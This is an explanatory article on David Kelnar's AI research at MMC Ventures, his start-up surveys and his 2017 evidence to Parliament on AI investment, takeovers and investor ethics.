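# David Kelnar: career, AI research at MMC Ventures and evidence to Parliament

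## Kelnar's career and the research post at MMC Ventures

David Kelnar is a London investment banker who led research at MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm, from 2016 until about 2020. There he wrote a primer on artificial intelligence for general readers (2016), a survey of British AI start-ups (2017) and *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a book-length report that the firm published with Barclays. He also gave evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee in October 2017.

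All of this research came before ChatGPT, and it drew a large audience by the standards of investor research. By MMC Ventures' own figures, 100,000 people had read the 2019 report or watched the keynote by June 2019, though that total does not separate readers from viewers. The firm's launch notice, *MMC releases ground breaking new AI research*, lists coverage in the Financial Times, CNBC, Bloomberg and Forbes. The research appealed to people partly because it used plain language and partly because Kelnar's team had counted Europe's AI companies itself.

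A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. It hopes to sell those shares at a profit when a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. Many of the companies fail before then, so a fund usually depends on a few big successes. Early-stage investing provides a company's first outside money, which comes from wealthy individuals ("angels"), then from a seed round, then from a larger round called Series A. A company at that stage may have a product and a few customers, but its accounts give an investor very little to analyse.

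Most of Kelnar's work concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which software improves at a task by training on data instead of following rules written by people. A fraud detector, for example, can learn from past card transactions to recognise suspicious ones.

### Before MMC

Kelnar took a double first in philosophy at Cambridge (first-class results in both parts of the degree), according to Techsylvania's *David Kelnar*, a conference speaker page. Houlihan Lokey's *David Kelnar*, the profile on his present employer's site, lists an MA in philosophy. That is probably the same degree, since Cambridge turns its BA into an MA after a few years, with no further study required.

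Kelnar then moved into finance, joining Goldman Sachs in 2002 as an equity research analyst, according to Houlihan Lokey's (2023) press release announcing Kelnar's hiring. Equity analysts study publicly traded companies and advise investors on whether to buy their shares. Kelnar later co-managed the bank's research on European software companies in London, then worked at a New York hedge fund. Private Equity Wire's *Jon Coker appointed co-managing partner MMC Ventures* identifies the fund as Calypso Capital. The speaker page describes Kelnar's role across the two jobs as analyst and investor in European technology.

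Kelnar then spent eight years running young companies, as founding chief executive of one and founding chief financial officer of another. The 2016 hiring notice gives seven years, and most later profiles give eight. The current Houlihan Lokey staff profile gives "nearly two decades", but that includes advising companies as well as founding and running them. The speaker page describes both as consumer service technology companies. None of these profiles names the companies or gives dates. According to the Houlihan Lokey profile, Kelnar's last job before MMC was as chief financial officer of a digital health company "that listed in New York". This may be the start-up where Kelnar was founding chief financial officer, but the profiles don't confirm it. Counting back eight years from 2016, this period began around 2008, which leaves about six years for Goldman and Calypso together.

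Kelnar came to AI as a software analyst who had also run start-ups and managed their money. This record includes no technical training in the field, and the MMC research is best read with that background in mind.

### MMC Ventures and the "Insights team"

MMC hired Kelnar as investment director and head of research in 2016, when it also made Jon Coker joint managing partner with the founder, Bruce Macfarlane. Unquote's *MMC promotes Coker to managing partner, hires Kelnar* gives the same two titles. Kelnar was still an investment director when the Lords committee met on 24 October 2017. NOAH Conference's *NOAH18 London Speaker Book* (2018) lists him as partner and head of research, so he was promoted between those dates.

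MMC was a fairly small firm. According to the NOAH speaker book, it had between 11 and 25 employees, managed a little over £220 million and made about £35 million of new investments a year. It had operated since 2000 and had backed more than 50 companies from the seed and Series A stages, typically starting with £2–5 million and investing up to £15 million over time. Its money came through several channels, including a fund under the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives private investors tax relief for buying shares in small companies, and a £14 million fund that MMC managed with the Mayor of London. The best-known consumer companies in its portfolio were Gousto, which sells recipe boxes, and the florist Bloom & Wild.

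According to UK Parliament's transcript, Kelnar told the Lords about leading "the Insights team", a research group that looked for emerging areas where new companies could create value, including AI, studied the technology in depth, and then helped MMC find and invest in the best early-stage companies in those areas. The hiring notice was blunter about the purpose, stating that Kelnar would lead the team "to deliver exceptional returns". The 2019 report adds that the team also supports companies after MMC has invested in them. It lists two people under research, Kelnar and a research manager, Asen Kostadinov.

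The work differs from what Kelnar had done at Goldman. An analyst of listed companies starts with published accounts and a known set of competitors. For start-ups in a new field, there may be no reliable list of competitors, so somebody has to build one before comparing them. Kelnar described doing this for AI at a panel that the BBC's Datalab team held in London on 16 January 2019. *Show me the ML-oney* (Basso, 2019) reports that he had tried to understand the field by mapping Europe's AI start-ups, and arrived at 1,600 companies, 500 of them in the UK. MMC can also use such a map to find companies it might want to invest in.

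That panel is the best documented of Kelnar's public appearances from these years, apart from the Lords session, which has a full transcript. The others on record are a talk at Techsylvania, a Romanian technology conference, and a fireside chat at NOAH in London in 2018. The Techsylvania programme is undated but still lists him as investment director.

According to Basso's account of the BBC evening, Kelnar answered a question about ethics by pointing to new frameworks of rules and checks. He suggested ALGO-CARE, a checklist that Durham Constabulary used for algorithms in policing, as a possible model. He thought that whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions should depend on its use, and named loans, surveillance and bail as cases where explanation matters most. The panel also agreed that software would eventually automate venture capital. Kelnar was looking forward to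 this, partly because it might help with problems such as gender diversity. Whether it helped would depend on how the software learned, since a system trained on past funding decisions can pick up any bias in them.

### MMC's money in AI

MMC had a large financial interest in the subject of Kelnar's research. When Lord Swinfen asked whether start-ups could get funds relatively easily, Kelnar volunteered that about 2% of all UK start-ups were AI start-ups, while about 53% of the capital MMC had invested over the previous 12 months had gone into "AI first companies". The two percentages are not quite comparable, because MMC only considers technology companies, but the firm was clearly concentrating its investments in AI.

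MMC continued to invest in AI companies, making 20 such investments in the 24 months before the 2019 report, according to its introduction. These made up 50% of the capital MMC had invested. At £35 million a year, half is about £17 million. In the report's next sentence, MMC invites early-stage AI companies to get in touch.

| Period | Share of MMC's invested capital going to AI companies | Where the figure appears |
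|---|---|---|
| 12 months to October 2017 | About 53% | Kelnar's evidence to the Lords |
| 24 months to early 2019 | 50%, across 20 investments | The 2019 report |

These periods overlap by some months, so they are not independent readings. MMC also decided for itself which of its investments counted as AI.

The research informed MMC's own decisions and also advertised the firm to founders, who can often choose their investors. This promotional purpose gives readers some reason for caution, because MMC had put half its recent money into AI start-ups and stood to gain if other investors, corporate customers and ministers came to believe that such companies would do well. I would expect any resulting bias to appear mostly in forecasts and in the choice of what to emphasise, and much less in something like a count of companies, which a rival could check.

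MMC also had a financial reason to be wary of AI hype, because believing it would mean overpaying for shares. At the BBC panel, Kelnar observed that AI companies were raising more money than other start-ups, and at higher valuations. Higher valuations benefited MMC as an existing shareholder but made new investments more expensive. The firm needed to know which companies had AI at the core of their products and which only used the label, and it stood to lose its own investors' money if the research team got this wrong.

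Investors also see information that private companies do not have to publish in much detail. Founders who want money show them business plans and sales figures and tell them what is going badly. The 2019 report draws on 400 discussions with people in the field, and a firm with money to invest can get such conversations more easily than most academics. As an example of what MMC could observe, Kelnar told the Lords about an early-stage AI company that a large overseas company had bought within the previous three years. Some of the proceeds went into other young AI companies and some into MMC's own fund, while founders started new companies and managers joined or advised others. Kelnar did not name the company, so outsiders could not check the account, and it is a single case that turned out well for MMC.

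A subtler problem with an investor's view is that it depends on which founders seek funding and what they choose to say. At the BBC panel the moderator, Gabriel Straub, asked about "acqui-hiring", where a large company buys a start-up just to get its staff. Kelnar called this a myth in the UK, on the grounds that nine in ten AI start-ups sell to other businesses and seek funding for a business plan, with no plan to be bought. But founders pitching to a venture capital firm will present a business plan. Those hoping for a quick sale to a technology giant have little reason to mention it, and may never approach a fund. Kelnar may have been right about acqui-hiring, but what founders tell investors is weak evidence for it. Kelnar's remark that evening that a shortage of talent, not capital, was holding start-ups back calls for similar caution, because Kelnar's firm had capital to invest.

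### After MMC

Kelnar left MMC in or around early 2020. Only a financial directory, Zonebourse's *David Kelnar*, gives a month, February 2020. The directory also lists his Houlihan Lokey job as a past one, which the bank's own staff page contradicts, so its dates are not very reliable. But February 2020 is consistent with his next job, since by April 2023 he had spent three years at Numis, a London investment bank, as managing director and head of growth capital solutions.

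On 12 April 2023 Houlihan Lokey, an American investment bank, announced that Kelnar had joined its London office as a managing director to lead its European work on equity private placements. In a private placement a company sells shares to a small group of chosen investors instead of to the public. The adviser finds those investors and helps settle the terms. Kelnar had moved from choosing companies for a fund to helping companies raise money from funds, usually at a much later stage than MMC's seed and Series A deals.

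In the new job, AI was one investment theme among several. Kelnar told Partsakoulaki (2023), in *Houlihan Lokey hires new capital markets MD from Numis*, that the market had "reset" since its 2021 peak and that investors were now favouring subscription software, sustainability, deep tech and AI. The deals on Kelnar's staff profile range well beyond AI and include fundraisings for the payments company Klarna, the grocery delivery company Getir, the online car dealer Cazoo and the drone maker Tekever. Houlihan Lokey's *Europe Defence Deal Surge Positive for LPs, GPs* points to a later article in Private Equity International that quotes Kelnar on the rise in European defence investment. The closest equivalent to the old research post is Houlihan Lokey's *Growth Investor Survey*, a recurring poll of investors in larger private companies, for which Kelnar is one of four contacts. The staff profile,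 which now places Kelnar in the bank's Capital Solutions Group, mentions no further research on AI.

MMC kept the research post. Its head of research is now Advika Jalan, who, according to MMC Ventures' *Advika Jalan*, had also been an equity research analyst at Goldman Sachs and later helped set up financial technology research at the London broker Peel Hunt. An investor directory, Beaconstone VC's *MMC Ventures* (2026), still listed Jalan in the post in April 2026. It is unclear who ran the team immediately after Kelnar. In June 2024 two of the firm's investors, Simon Menashy and Charlotte Barttelot, discussed how they use the in-house research team when deciding what to back on a podcast, Novoa's *PodKast 225* (2024).

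## The 2016 primer on AI and the 2017 survey of UK start-ups

Kelnar's first widely read work on AI was "The fourth industrial revolution: a primer on Artificial Intelligence (AI)". MMC published it on its Medium page in late 2016, the same year it hired Kelnar. The primer introduced AI to readers with no background in it and traced its development since the 1950s. MMC had a commercial reason to publish it, since the firm thought AI was at least as important a change in computing as the moves to mobile and cloud.

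The American venture capitalist Fred Wilson recommended the primer that December in "AI", a post on his blog, AVC. He praised its clarity and reproduced its chart of how AI, machine learning and deep learning relate, but liked best its explanation of why AI had taken off in the previous five years. Readers' comments were more mixed. One found the primer almost too friendly to investors and the general public, and another criticised anyone who wrote "AI" when, in the commenter's view, the boom was really in machine learning. That was a fair criticism of the industry's language, though the primer's chart does separate the terms.

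### How deep learning works

AI is the broadest of the three terms and covers any hardware or software whose behaviour appears intelligent. As Kelnar explained in MMC Ventures' 2019 report, this includes older programs that only follow rules written by people. PROSPECTOR, a 1977 system from the research institute SRI International, used more than 1,000 such rules to judge where to drill for minerals, and it correctly predicted a molybdenum deposit in Washington State. Machine learning is the part of AI that learns from data, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses many-layered networks of artificial neurons. Plenty of machine learning uses other methods, such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees and were used by nearly half of data scientists.

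Kelnar uses spotting dogs in photographs as an example of a task that needs deep learning. Dogs vary too much for anyone to write rules that cover them all. Ordinary machine learning helps only partly, because a programmer still has to choose which features of the picture the software should use. In deep learning, the network also finds the features.

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and produces an output that depends on the total. Kelnar gives no worked figures, but a neuron with two inputs can show how learning happens. Suppose it receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, 1 for bright and 0 for dark, and should output 1 only at an edge where the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. It outputs 1 when its total is above 0.5. The weights start at 0.6 for the left pixel and 0 for the right, and after each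 mistake the training program changes the weight of every bright pixel by 0.2.

| Pixels shown | Weights (left, right) | Total | Output | Right answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Lower both weights |
| Only left bright | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | Raise the left weight |
| Both bright | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Only left bright | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | None |

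After two corrections, the neuron gets every case right, including the two not in the table. The corrections, not a programmer's rule, produced the negative weight that makes brightness on the right count against this kind of edge.

A deep network joins many neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In Kelnar's example of a face-recognition network, the first layers detect edges and other local contrasts. Later layers combine these into larger features, and the last gives a probability that the picture shows a face. Training usually requires many labelled pictures. It adjusts all the weights slightly, using calculus to work out how much each one contributed to the error. The method needs a lot of data and computing power, and even its developers can struggle to explain why a network made a particular prediction.

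Kelnar summed this up with the slogan "we model the brain, not the world". In the 2019 text he also concedes that artificial neurons imitate real ones only crudely, which is more accurate. Some of Wilson's readers had objected to comparisons between AI and the brain in 2016. Kelnar also makes a small technical error in the chapter by calling networks with feedback connections "recursive" instead of "recurrent", the usual term, which he uses correctly two chapters later.

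### Why AI took off

Kelnar dates the first workable design for a multilayer neural network to 1965, so any explanation of the boom has to include what had changed since then. Wilson's summary of the primer lists four causes, and the 2019 report lists seven.

| Cause | In Wilson's 2016 summary | Evidence Kelnar gave in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Yes | In 2015 a Microsoft system identified objects in pictures with 95.1% accuracy, against 94.9% for people |
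| More training data | Yes | ImageNet offered 14.2 million hand-labelled images free of charge |
| Specialised hardware | Yes | Training speed for certain networks rose 50-fold in three years from 2013 |
| Cloud services | Yes | Developers could rent ready-made image recognition, speech and translation tools |
| Open source software | No | Google released its TensorFlow framework in November 2015 |
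| Investment | No | Funding of early-stage AI companies rose fifteenfold in five years, to an estimated $15 billion in 2018 |
| Public and business interest | No | The share of Google searches for "machine learning" rose more than sevenfold in six years |

Chip makers developed graphics processors in the 1990s for 3D games, where moving the camera through a scene requires many matrix calculations at once. Training a neural network requires the same kind of arithmetic, so these processors happened to suit it very well.

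Unlike the other causes, investment and interest were also results of AI's success. Money came in after the systems started working, and then paid for more progress. Kelnar acknowledged this by describing a "virtuous cycle". One of Wilson's readers had already proposed "investor money chasing the next big thing" as a fifth cause in 2016. The longer list explains the spread of AI through business better than the original four causes, which explain more about why the technology began to work. Even among those four, cloud services mostly helped adoption.

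Hardware and investment have since become even more important. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), 66% of companies answering a question about their inputs expected to need more computing power. Phill Robinson, who chairs a network of European software executives, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the frontier AI "ship has sailed" for Britain. He blamed the cost of computing and the cost and availability of electricity.

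Neither list mentions electricity, and both describe hardware mainly as getting faster. Kelnar wrote in 2019 that the seven developments had "irreversibly reduced" the difficulty, time and cost of building basic AI systems. He was right about basic systems, but developers at the frontier used the cheaper computing to train far larger models, and their total costs rose.

The 2019 list also omits the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017 and from which today's large language models developed. The list's examples of algorithms are convolutional networks, which suit images, and recurrent networks, which process speech and text in sequence. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, which needs no human labels, so the supply of usable training data turned out to be far larger than hand-labelled collections like ImageNet would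 suggest.

### Counting British AI companies

On 21 December 2016, weeks after the primer, MMC published a study of 226 British AI start-ups. Meyer (2016) shared it on a business website in *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*. MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2017* (2017) followed with a bigger survey. The report was for executives, entrepreneurs and investors, and combined new data with more than 400 discussions with people in the field.

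Kelnar gave the main results to the Lords AI Committee in October 2017. According to UK Parliament's transcript, MMC had found over 400 early-stage software companies with AI "truly at the heart" of what they offered. The companies also had to be independent, according to Growth Business' *UK AI start-ups on the rise*, which would have excluded DeepMind because Google already owned it. Whether AI is at the heart of a product is a matter of judgement, and careful analysts could disagree about many companies. Kelnar did not tell the committee how MMC had found them. For its 2019 map, the firm credited three commercial databases, Beauhurst, Crunchbase and Tracxn, and it may well have used similar sources in 2017.

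Since 2014, founders had started a new AI company in the UK every five days on average, or 73 a year. New companies can therefore account for only about 60 of the 170 or more that MMC added between its two studies. The others must have existed already, so MMC either searched more widely the second time or changed what it counted. The founding rate also implies that about two thirds of the 400 were under four years old, which fits Kelnar's figure that two thirds had raised only angel or seed money.

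More than 80% of the companies sold to other businesses, 10% sold directly to consumers and 10% were developing core technology with uses in many fields. Finance, healthcare and retail were the most popular industries, while about one company in seven served marketing and advertising departments. Kelnar thought founders had chosen sensibly, because these areas had plenty of prediction problems, fairly accessible data and results customers could measure. Fewer start-ups served manufacturing or made software for companies' own finance departments than the size of those markets might justify.

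By MMC's count, the UK had about half of all European AI start-ups, though the firm's 2019 count put the share at a third. Kelnar also said that the proportion of start-ups working on AI was slightly higher in the UK than in the rest of Europe or the United States.

In Barclays' *New research identifies the age of the AI entrepreneur as one* (2019), Kelnar said that the 2017 report had shown AI "at a tipping point, poised to proliferate". The number of start-ups supports that better than their sales do. Around 40% had yet to receive recurring revenue, according to Growth Business, which attributed this partly to buyers not yet knowing what AI could do. Selling to large companies and fitting the software into their existing systems also took a long time.

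### What founders found difficult

Founders told MMC about three main obstacles, the first of which was hiring. David Benigson of Signal Media and Fabio Kuhn of Vortexa, both chief executives of young AI companies, called it their biggest challenge. Start-ups were competing with banks and global technology companies for the same few specialists.

The second obstacle was training data, which Kelnar described to the Lords as a chicken-and-egg problem. A start-up needs customers' data to build a good product, but customers want to see that the product already works for somebody else. The third was what Kelnar called "productising" AI. Chris McCann, chief executive of snap40, said the difficulty was taking something that worked in the lab and making it work across a diverse population. Kelnar expected the talent shortage to continue in the short term and the data problem for somewhat longer,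 but thought better technology and wider access to data might gradually make productising easier.

The skills shortage has lasted. In the UK government study, 71% of respondents expected their need for skills to grow. Funding, which was not on Kelnar's list, was also a serious problem, and 53% said the ease of raising equity had significantly affected whether they met their goals over the previous year. Funding conditions may have worsened since 2017, but founders may also have been more candid with a government survey than with a possible investor. Data is the obstacle that has changed most. A start-up can now show a working product much earlier by renting a language model that already handles ordinary English and adding a customer's documents to it, though it then depends on the company that owns the model.

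### The "second wave"

Kelnar's main conclusion from the survey was that British AI had entered a second wave. In Unquote's *Artificial intelligence offers smart opportunities for PE* (September 2017), he described a first wave in which firms developed and acquired basic capabilities. Large technology companies had bought several of the British start-ups involved, including the video compression company Magic Pony, which Twitter bought for $150 million. Second-wave companies applied AI to a single business function, such as security, or to a single industry, such as health.

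Access to data partly explains why so many of the start-ups sold to businesses. A new consumer app has no users and so no data to learn from, which Kelnar called the "cold start" challenge. A company that sells to businesses can train its software on records its customers already hold, once it has persuaded the first few to share them.

The percentages Kelnar gave the Lords show that most British AI start-ups in 2017 were applying the technology. Showing that founders had shifted toward this kind of work would require the same percentages for earlier years.

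Very few British companies develop general-purpose models, although the rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of such models resembles a return to the first wave. The UK government study found 5,862 AI firms in 2024 and used software to tag each one with the technologies it was developing or applying. Only 3% were tagged for developing large language models, 2% for training foundation models (general models that others can adapt) and 1% for frontier models. A quarter were tagged for "sub-frontier" work, which involves smaller models. The study also includes large companies for which AI is a sideline, so its percentages are not directly comparable with MMC's, but Kelnar's claim has held up well when measured by number of companies.

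It holds up less well when measured by investment. In the 2019 report, core technology companies made up a tenth of European AI start-ups but attracted a fifth of the venture capital. The British AI companies that raised the most in 2024 were Wayve, Synthesia, ElevenLabs and Stability AI. Stability AI is known for general image models, while Wayve develops its own models solely for driving. Companies like Wayve belong to both of Kelnar's waves. Counting companies also gives a laboratory whose model thousands of businesses rent the same weight as a three-person marketing start-up.

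Those businesses now have to worry about competition from their suppliers. In *Molten's UK Generative AI Market Map 2025* (2025), Molten Ventures expects foundation model companies to keep moving "up the stack", which means selling finished applications themselves. Vitomir Jevremovic, another of Wilson's commenters, had similarly warned in 2016 that it was risky to build a business on AI that somebody else owned. Robinson's answer, in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, was to choose specialist markets too small to interest Anthropic.

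MMC still favours applied AI. At the same hearing, Simon Menashy, a partner at MMC, recommended that pension funds investing in private British companies consider those selling AI to finance, healthcare and the life sciences, as well as cyber-security firms. He expected the funds to get exposure to foundation models through the shares they already held in global technology companies.

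## Evidence to Parliament in 2017

Kelnar gave evidence in Parliament twice in 2017. He spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) on 10 July and to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords AI Committee) on 24 October. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired the group and chaired the committee. An all-party group is an informal group of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and has no official powers. The House of Lords appointed the committee in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI.

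### The APPG AI meeting

Kelnar was one of six speakers at the July meeting, which was about how AI was changing markets and business models. APPG AI's own account, *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017), gives the date and records 105 attendees, six of them parliamentarians.

He described MMC's analysis of 300 British software start-ups, 60% of which were less than three years old. MMC's 2016 study had included 226 AI start-ups, and Kelnar reported 400 or more to the Lords in October.

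Kelnar also presented the 17-factor framework MMC used to judge AI companies. Some factors were commercial, such as how much money a product would make or save for a customer and how expensive the alternatives were. Others were technical, such as whether a company's old data would stay useful. MMC contrasted fraud detection companies, which can test a new algorithm on past transactions, with chatbot companies. A chatbot company that changes its replies cannot know how past users would have answered the new ones, so its old conversations lose much of their value.

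The framework also covered problems that machine learning handles badly. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tested algorithms that recommended sending home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because the data showed that fewer of them died. Fewer died because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which the data did not include.

Kelnar estimated that individuals bought about 87% of car insurance, but his main forecast was that car ownership would drop sharply as manufacturers began selling transport by the journey and insuring the vehicles themselves. He seems to have given no date more specific than the next few years. British drivers still mostly own and insure their own cars.

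### Opportunities, spin-outs and public data

Kelnar appeared at the Lords session with Eileen Burbidge, a partner at the venture capital firm Passion Capital and chair of the government-funded body Tech City UK, and Libby Kinsey, a former technology investor whose organisation, Project Juno, promoted European AI start-ups. UK Parliament's *Research, development and investment in artificial intelligence in the UK* (2017) listed possible questions beforehand, so the witnesses could prepare. All three worked in or around start-ups and were unlikely to argue for slowing them down.

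Asked about the opportunities and risks of the next decade, Kelnar began with benefits to society, including cheaper healthcare, fewer road accidents and higher farm output. For the economy, he cited an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add up to £232 billion, or 10.3%, to UK GDP by 2030. Reaching that maximum would have required about three quarters of a percentage point of extra growth every year from 2017. Third, he saw an opportunity for new companies, including the kind MMC backed, to overtake established ones as business models changed.

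Kelnar had promised to cover the most significant risks too, but at this stage he named only shortages of data and skills, which are mainly risks to AI companies. Burbidge worried more about workers who would lose their jobs without retraining. Two weeks earlier, according to UK Parliament's transcripts, Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times had asked the committee whether all the wealth would go to the owners of the AI and its data, and PwC's total does not show how it would be distributed.

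Lord Holmes asked what stopped universities from turning AI research into products. Kelnar, who credited David Grimm of Albion Ventures for the analysis, blamed an ownership model that universities had developed for life sciences. A university takes a large stake in a new spin-out company in return for patents and support, and expects later investors to dilute that stake. If each funding round gives new investors 20% of the company, a university that starts with 50% has about 20% left after four rounds. If the company needs only two rounds, the university could start with 32% and end with the same share, leaving the founders with much more.

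Kelnar argued that AI spin-outs were in the second position because they needed less capital and their main asset was the researchers' expertise. He recommended experiments like Founder's Choice, a pilot at Imperial College London that let founders keep more shares if they needed less help. He also wanted better links between researchers and experienced managers. Kinsey added that universities reward academics for publishing, while companies may want secrecy.

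The argument about expertise still seems right, but the argument about capital is now weak for companies that develop their own large models. David Silver, a leading British AI researcher, has raised more than $1 billion in seed funding alone, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Clement-Jones then asked what return taxpayers should expect when companies use public data. Kelnar doubted that any of the three witnesses had a particular view, but urged the committee to think long term, because people benefit as patients and consumers as well as through any money the state receives. Mike Lynch, the technology investor who spoke alongside Kelnar in July, had been warier. According to APPG AI, he feared that the NHS would give medical AI companies its data and then pay them too much for the resulting products. Kelnar's answer does not deal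 with this problem, since patients benefit only if the NHS can afford what the companies make. Kinsey had already asked for the value of public data to stay in the UK.

### Foreign takeovers

The peers pressed hardest on whether Britain should stop foreign companies from buying its AI start-ups. Google had bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, in 2014. Lord Hollick said that DeepMind had told the committee of real concerns about overseas ownership, though it had negotiated arrangements that kept the business in Britain.

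Kinsey thought the question deserved attention because AI was strategically important to nations. She said start-ups sold early because European funds were smaller and more cautious than American ones and needed successful sales to build a track record, and because founders on low pay found a large offer hard to refuse. A growing AI company also needed data, specialists and computing power that a big buyer already had. She proposed making these easier to get in Britain, along with investment from large funds willing to wait longer for a return.

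Burbidge saw no reason to protect AI more than energy, water or PizzaExpress. Kelnar agreed that blocking takeovers "would do far more harm than good". A successful sale encourages other founders and attracts investors. Some of the proceeds also go into new start-ups, as in the case he had described earlier. The buyer can offer a young company technical help and access to customers worldwide. For companies that wanted to stay independent, he recommended more growth capital and guidance on expanding abroad.

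This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one for the claim that Britain loses nothing from early sales, because a company that grew large and listed its shares in London would also give its founders and investors money to reinvest. MMC also had an interest in the matter, because it profits from such sales.

Viscount Ridley asked whether the witnesses would have been comfortable with a Russian firm buying DeepMind. Burbidge replied that the risks resembled those of foreign-owned infrastructure. Kelnar wanted to respond, but the chairman moved on. Kelnar had already made an exception for "somewhat extreme examples of national security" without explaining which cases would count. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 later gave ministers wide discretion over such cases. Buyers must notify the government before taking over companies in certain sensitive fields, including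 AI, and ministers can block the deal.

### Whether investors have an ethical duty

In Question 52, Lord Swinfen asked whether investors had a duty to ensure that AI was developed ethically, how they should do it, and whether such development should be regulated.

Burbidge said that, strictly speaking, investors had no duty to invest ethically, because their first obligation was to the people whose money they managed. She thought most investors used their consciences anyway, and hoped that ethical companies would also earn more, though she called this a hypothesis. Kinsey thought the only way to require ethical investing was through a fund's investors, known as limited partners, who could insist on it when choosing a fund manager.

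Kelnar went further than either. He accepted that the law imposed no such requirement, but thought investors had "quite a significant duty" to the entrepreneurs, managers and employees they support to encourage responsible behaviour. He said they should start by understanding the potential harms of AI, including job displacement, entrenched bias, greater social inequality, more concentrated economic power, trade-offs between privacy and security, and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions.

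As Kelnar worded it, investors owe this duty to people inside the companies. He did not say what investors owe people outside them, such as someone denied a loan by a biased system.

Kelnar's proposals were more specific than anything the other two witnesses offered. Some were for the industry as a whole, such as joining public debates honestly, making venture capital firms more diverse, and working with academics, think tanks and corporations on ways to assess risk. For individual investments, he proposed that investors screen candidates for their ability and willingness to be "responsible stewards", challenge companies about their plans for reducing risks, and monitor whether they kept to those plans.

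These steps could work, at least in principle. A fund has most influence before it invests, when the founders want its money, and it can require a plan for reducing risks as a condition of the deal. It can also negotiate a board seat or a right to regular information. It has less influence afterwards, because an early-stage investor usually owns a minority of the shares and cannot order a change on its own, though it can refuse to invest again. Asked whether MMC would take a leading role, Kelnar replied, "It is very important to us." He did not explain what the firm would do if a company ignored its plan.

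Whether investors would use this influence depends a lot on the harm. Preventing some of the harms Kelnar listed would also protect the investment, while preventing others could reduce its value. Kelnar did not make this distinction himself.

| Harm on Kelnar's list | Would preventing it protect the investment? |
|---|---|
| Job displacement | Rarely, because saving labour is often what customers pay for |
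| Entrenched bias | Often, if the bias makes predictions worse or drives customers away |
| Social inequality | Hardly ever, because no single company bears the cost |
| Concentrated economic power | No, if the company is the one gaining the power |
| Privacy and security trade-offs | Sometimes, if a mistake would bring fines or lose customers |
| Poor explainability | Often, if buyers such as banks have to justify their decisions |

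MMC's own framework illustrates the conflict. The firm checked training data for bias, which any careful investor would do because biased data can ruin a product. But it looked for software that reduced customers' costs through automation, and noted that human labour was often the most expensive alternative. It also favoured companies with a "data network effect", in which more customers bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. This can be very good for users, but it is also how a company comes to dominate its market. An investor who took all six harms seriously would sometimes have to turn down the companies that scored best on this framework.

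Competition between investors makes this harder. Burbidge had told the committee that good start-ups could always find funding, so a founder who disliked MMC's conditions could probably go elsewhere. Kinsey's suggestion would help, because a large pension fund could set the same terms for every venture capital firm it backed. This would still depend on pension funds caring about the issue and checking that the firms followed the terms.

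After Swinfen asked whether civil servants knew enough to write the rules, Kelnar said he was not "an advocate for general, somewhat broad-based regulation in this regard". It is unclear whether he meant rules for investors or for AI developers. He opposed broad regulation because he did not have a good understanding of how it would work, and because he thought AI was no different from other areas of society and commerce, where good conduct comes down to individuals. Burbidge agreed, and expected customers to favour companies with ethics boards and clear principles.

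Kelnar's second reason could equally support regulation, since medicines, cars and consumer lending all have detailed rules. His doubt that one set of rules could cover everything called AI was better founded, because software that recommends films and software that reads cancer scans can do very different kinds of damage. But nothing he told the committee excluded separate rules for particular uses.

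The law can also give rights to people who have no contract with the company or its investors. At a later session, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter asked the committee to support a legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions, so that people could challenge those they thought discriminatory. An investor's private monitoring gives them no comparable right, because they would never see the results.

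Clear rules can even help investment. Burbidge had complained shortly before that data regulation was either too restrictive or too ambiguous for anyone to invest heavily in companies built on using that data. Passion was backing companies that made tools for handling data while it waited for the rules to become clear. But the cost of complying would fall most heavily on small companies, and a badly written law might have protected the technology giants that Kelnar's start-ups were trying to compete with.

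Kelnar's list of harms did not include loss of control over AI systems, in which advanced AI pursues its own ends and people cannot stop it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence knew of the idea. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, had reminded members that Stephen Hawking warned in an interview that AI might kill everyone within 40 or 50 years, but suggested that they need not worry about it in the near term. The committee took a similar view in its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), which called the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The omission was understandable for someone who mostly studied marketing and finance software, but it limits how far Kelnar's proposals can guide policy on more powerful systems, and a fund that monitors its own start-ups has no influence over a large laboratory in which it owns no shares.

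### The closing requests and the 2018 report

The Bishop of Oxford ended by asking each witness for one recommendation. Kelnar made two, asking for an easier visa system for skilled workers and a larger British Business Bank, the government-owned bank that helps finance smaller companies. Neither dealt with the harms he had listed. Burbidge also asked for more visas, while Kinsey wanted computing power and public data for start-ups, and money to replace what the UK would lose from the European Investment Fund after Brexit. MMC might have gained from Kelnar's second request, because the bank also invests in venture capital funds. A minister, Matt Hancock, told the committee that the bank supported about 40% of the capital at some stages of the market.

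Ministers acted on both subjects within a month, though Kelnar was one of many people asking them to. On 15 November the government doubled the number of "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year, and a week later the Budget gave the British Business Bank a £2.5 billion investment fund.

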